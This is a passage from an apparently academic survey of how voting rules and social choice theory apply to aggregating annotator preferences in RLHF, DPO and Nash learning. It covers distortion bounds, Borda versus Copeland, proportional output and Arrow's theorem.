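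These are worst-case results and do not show which rule does best on typical prompts. Alipour and Goyal also point out that choices depend on differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio. If everyone values one response at 0.01 and another at 0.1, the ratio is 10. If everyone values them at 0.51 and 0.6, the ratio is about 1.2, but annotators make the same choices because the difference is still 0.09.

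Goals other than average utility are also possible. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them ranks the first response higher. One comparison from each annotator is not enough to determine which response that rule should pick.

### What a KL limit does to RLHF and DPO

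Real training keeps the policy near the reference policy, so Gölz and colleagues also compare each method with the best policy within the same limit on KL divergence from the reference. Nash learning, which trains toward a maximal lottery, keeps its bound of κ because the best permitted policy is one of the opponents it has to match. The guarantee also holds when a KL penalty replaces the fixed limit.

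For RLHF, the worst case grows exponentially with η. With η = 10 and three responses a, b and c, one annotator in 2,200 might value b at 1 and the other two at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Annotators then rarely pick a or b over c, but b wins slightly more often than a because its few supporters almost always pick it. If c makes up more than about 99.94% of the compared responses, the reward model ranks b above a, even though a beats b in 73% of direct comparisons.

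Suppose the reference policy produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. A moderate KL limit then keeps c rare but lets training move probability freely between a and b. RLHF moves nearly all the probability to b, which gives an average utility of about 0.0005. The best permitted policy puts nearly all the probability on a, giving an average utility of 0.1, about 220 times as high.

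This example works only if developers compare responses that the model almost never produces. If they drew the compared responses from the reference policy, c would rarely appear and a would have the higher reward. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when responses are drawn this way. Their only lower bound for that case is the one for Borda without a KL limit.

The result is worse when developers do not draw the two responses in each pair independently. For every η, RLHF's distortion can then exceed any fixed number for some populations and pair distributions. DPO and RLHF share an optimum in this setting, so their distortion is always the same. Nash learning depends only on the preference matrix, so its bound still holds as long as every pair appears in the data. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry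 model to users' comparisons of language models and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Majority rule against breadth of support

The case for majority rule in the running example is that three of the five annotators prefer B to A. If training produces A, a majority would rather have had B, whereas no majority prefers any other response to B.

Defenders of Borda answer that A has broader support, since nobody ranks it last and two annotators rank B last. They can also use the rough measure of intensity described earlier, because the two annotators who prefer A put C between A and B, while the three who prefer B do not. This suggests that the minority has more at stake.

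Majoritarians can reply that this measure assumes each step down a ballot reduces utility by about the same amount. The best response from Borda's supporters is that majority rule also makes an assumption, that every preference between A and B is equally strong. Both assumptions can be wrong, so neither rule has a better welfare guarantee than the other.

Another argument for Borda is that it stays consistent when electorates merge. If one group's winner is also among the winners in another group, it should win when the two groups vote together. Suppose six annotators join the five in the running example. Two rank the responses A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. On their own, the six produce a three-way tie under both Borda and Copeland.

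| Electorate | Borda points for A, B and C | Borda winner | Copeland winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 7, 6, 2 | A | B |
| Added six | 6, 6, 6 | tie | tie |
| All eleven | 13, 12, 8 | A | A |

Adding a tied group changes the Copeland winner from B to A but does not change the Borda winner. Alipour and Goyal cite a theorem that Borda is the only rule that combines this kind of consistency with three other conditions: it treats all candidates alike, it follows the preferences of a single voter when there is only one, and it declares a tie when every pair splits evenly.

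A majoritarian need not accept that the six added annotators have no view about A and B. Four of them prefer A, so six of the eleven annotators in the combined electorate do, and a rule that follows majorities should change its answer. Maximal lotteries also have the weaker property of population consistency, and they still choose every Condorcet winner. But under maximal lotteries, a response can lose probability when an annotator ranks it higher. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* notes that this cannot happen under Borda.

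The dispute is much older than language models. Alipour and Goyal cite a long exchange of papers in which Donald Saari defended Borda and Mathias Risse defended Copeland. Alipour and Goyal conclude from their own bounds that neither rule dominates.

### Output in proportion to groups

Xiao and colleagues take a third position, that the output should reflect the split among annotators rather than a single winner. They call this goal group preference matching. If A and B are the only candidates and 60% of annotators prefer B, the model should, under this goal, produce B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. Without a KL penalty, Borda, Copeland and the maximal lottery all produce B every time, so the output doesn't reflect the other 40%, and it can flip completely when a close vote changes slightly.

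| View | Only A and B, with 60% preferring B | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | always B | always B |
| Borda | always B | always A |
| Proportional output | B 60%, A 40% | B 60%, A 40% |
| Highest average utility | depends on strength of preference | depends on strength of preference |

In the two-response case, A has the higher average utility if its supporters care, on average, more than one and a half times as much as B's supporters do.

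*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* turns the proportional view into a condition. If w(y) is the share of annotators who rank y first, the policy must satisfy

π(y) ≥ α · w(y) for every response y

for some α above zero, which may depend on the population. An α of 1 means exact proportionality. Borda and maximal lotteries violate the condition for every such α, because they can give no probability at all to a response that nearly half the annotators rank first. Random dictatorship satisfies it exactly, but comparisons do not always reveal the shares it needs. The paper's own method infers the possible shares from the preference matrix and chooses a policy close to them. An adjustable setting moves that policy toward the Condorcet winner.

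A KL penalty can produce proportional output by accident, as in the earlier two-response example with equal reference probabilities and β = 1. But with the same settings and every pair compared equally often, the running example gives A 51%, B 38% and C 11%, even though nobody ranks C first.

Proportional output gives users their preferred response less often than always producing the majority's choice. If users have the same preferences as the annotators, a randomly chosen user gets their preferred response 60% of the time from a model that always produces B, but only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) from the proportional model. Random dictatorship can also miss a compromise that everyone values almost as highly as their favourite, because it counts only first choices. Alipour and Goyal prove that its distortion can therefore grow almost linearly with the number of candidates when choices are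 sharp.

Supporters of proportionality can answer that an average doesn't show who loses. If the model always produces B, the minority never gets the response it prefers, and the same minority may lose on many prompts. Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to serve both groups, including showing users several responses or choosing a model that fits a user's stated preferences. In the 60/40 case, personalisation could give every user the response they prefer. Halpern and colleagues add that it could also narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

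### Disagreement as error

All these positions treat annotators' judgments as preferences to weigh against one another. When a question has a correct answer, however, the judgments may be attempts to find it. If 60% of annotators choose the correct calculation and 40% choose an incorrect one, a proportional model would give the incorrect one 40% of the time.

Halpern and colleagues accept that the usual approach has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. They object to treating disagreement as noise on questions where people's judgments differ by background and culture.

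Researchers can partly test which description fits by asking the same people twice. If every annotator has an independent 60% chance of picking B each time, a person's two answers will match 52% of the time. If 60% of annotators firmly prefer B and 40% firmly prefer A, the answers will always match. The test does not detect firmly held mistaken beliefs.

Treating disagreement as error still requires choosing a voting rule, because the best estimate of the correct ranking depends on how errors arise. Gölz and colleagues credit Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with showing in 2005 that every scoring rule gives the most likely ranking under some model of error. In the running example, A is the best estimate under the Bradley–Terry model. If every comparison instead has the same independent chance of being wrong, the most likely ranking is Kemeny's, which puts B first.

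### How far training resembles an election

Another objection is that training differs too much from an election for results about voting to apply. Dai and Fleisig's warning about single-winner results, described earlier, comes from comparing the two. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and normally every voter can vote on all of them. In training, each annotator sees only a few pairs, and the reward model must then generalize to responses, prompts and preferences not in the data. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model can satisfy a voting condition even though the policy trained on it does not.

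These differences limit what the theorems can predict about a particular model, but the conflict between annotators remains. A reward model still has to give A and B one score each when people disagree about them. Some voting concepts transfer better than others. Dai and Fleisig themselves proposed applying distortion to RLHF, and researchers can use it to evaluate the policy that users encounter.

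### What Arrow's theorem implies

Arrow's theorem applies to reward models because a reward function always puts the responses in a consistent order. If annotators can rank the responses in any way, every method except dictatorship violates either unanimity or the condition that the order of two responses depends only on annotators' preferences between those two.

Borda violates the condition about pairs, which is why annotators in the earlier misreporting examples could change the order of A and B by moving C. Copeland violates it too. If one of the three annotators who rank B, A, C moved C to first place, the majorities would form a cycle and B's lead over A in Copeland score would become a tie.

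The theorem shows that no rule can meet all the conditions for every possible set of rankings of three or more responses. It does not imply that every rule is equally bad or that aligning a model with a group of people is impossible. Majority rule meets all the conditions when there are only two responses, or when an odd number of annotators differ only in the answer length they prefer, as in the earlier example without cycles.

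A rule can also avoid the theorem by using different inputs or producing a different kind of output. Maximal lotteries change the output by returning probabilities. If developers knew everyone's utilities on a common scale, they could rank responses by average utility, which would respect unanimous preferences and compare any two responses using only their utilities. Comparisons do not supply those utilities, so developers would need other kinds of feedback.

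Some defenders of Borda reject Arrow's condition about pairs. Alipour and Goyal cite work by the economist Eric Maskin, who weakens it so that the order of two candidates may also depend on which others voters place between them. Borda is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition together with other standard ones. Whether Arrow's original condition is reasonable for training therefore depends on whether ranking C between A and B is evidence of how strongly an annotator prefers A to B.
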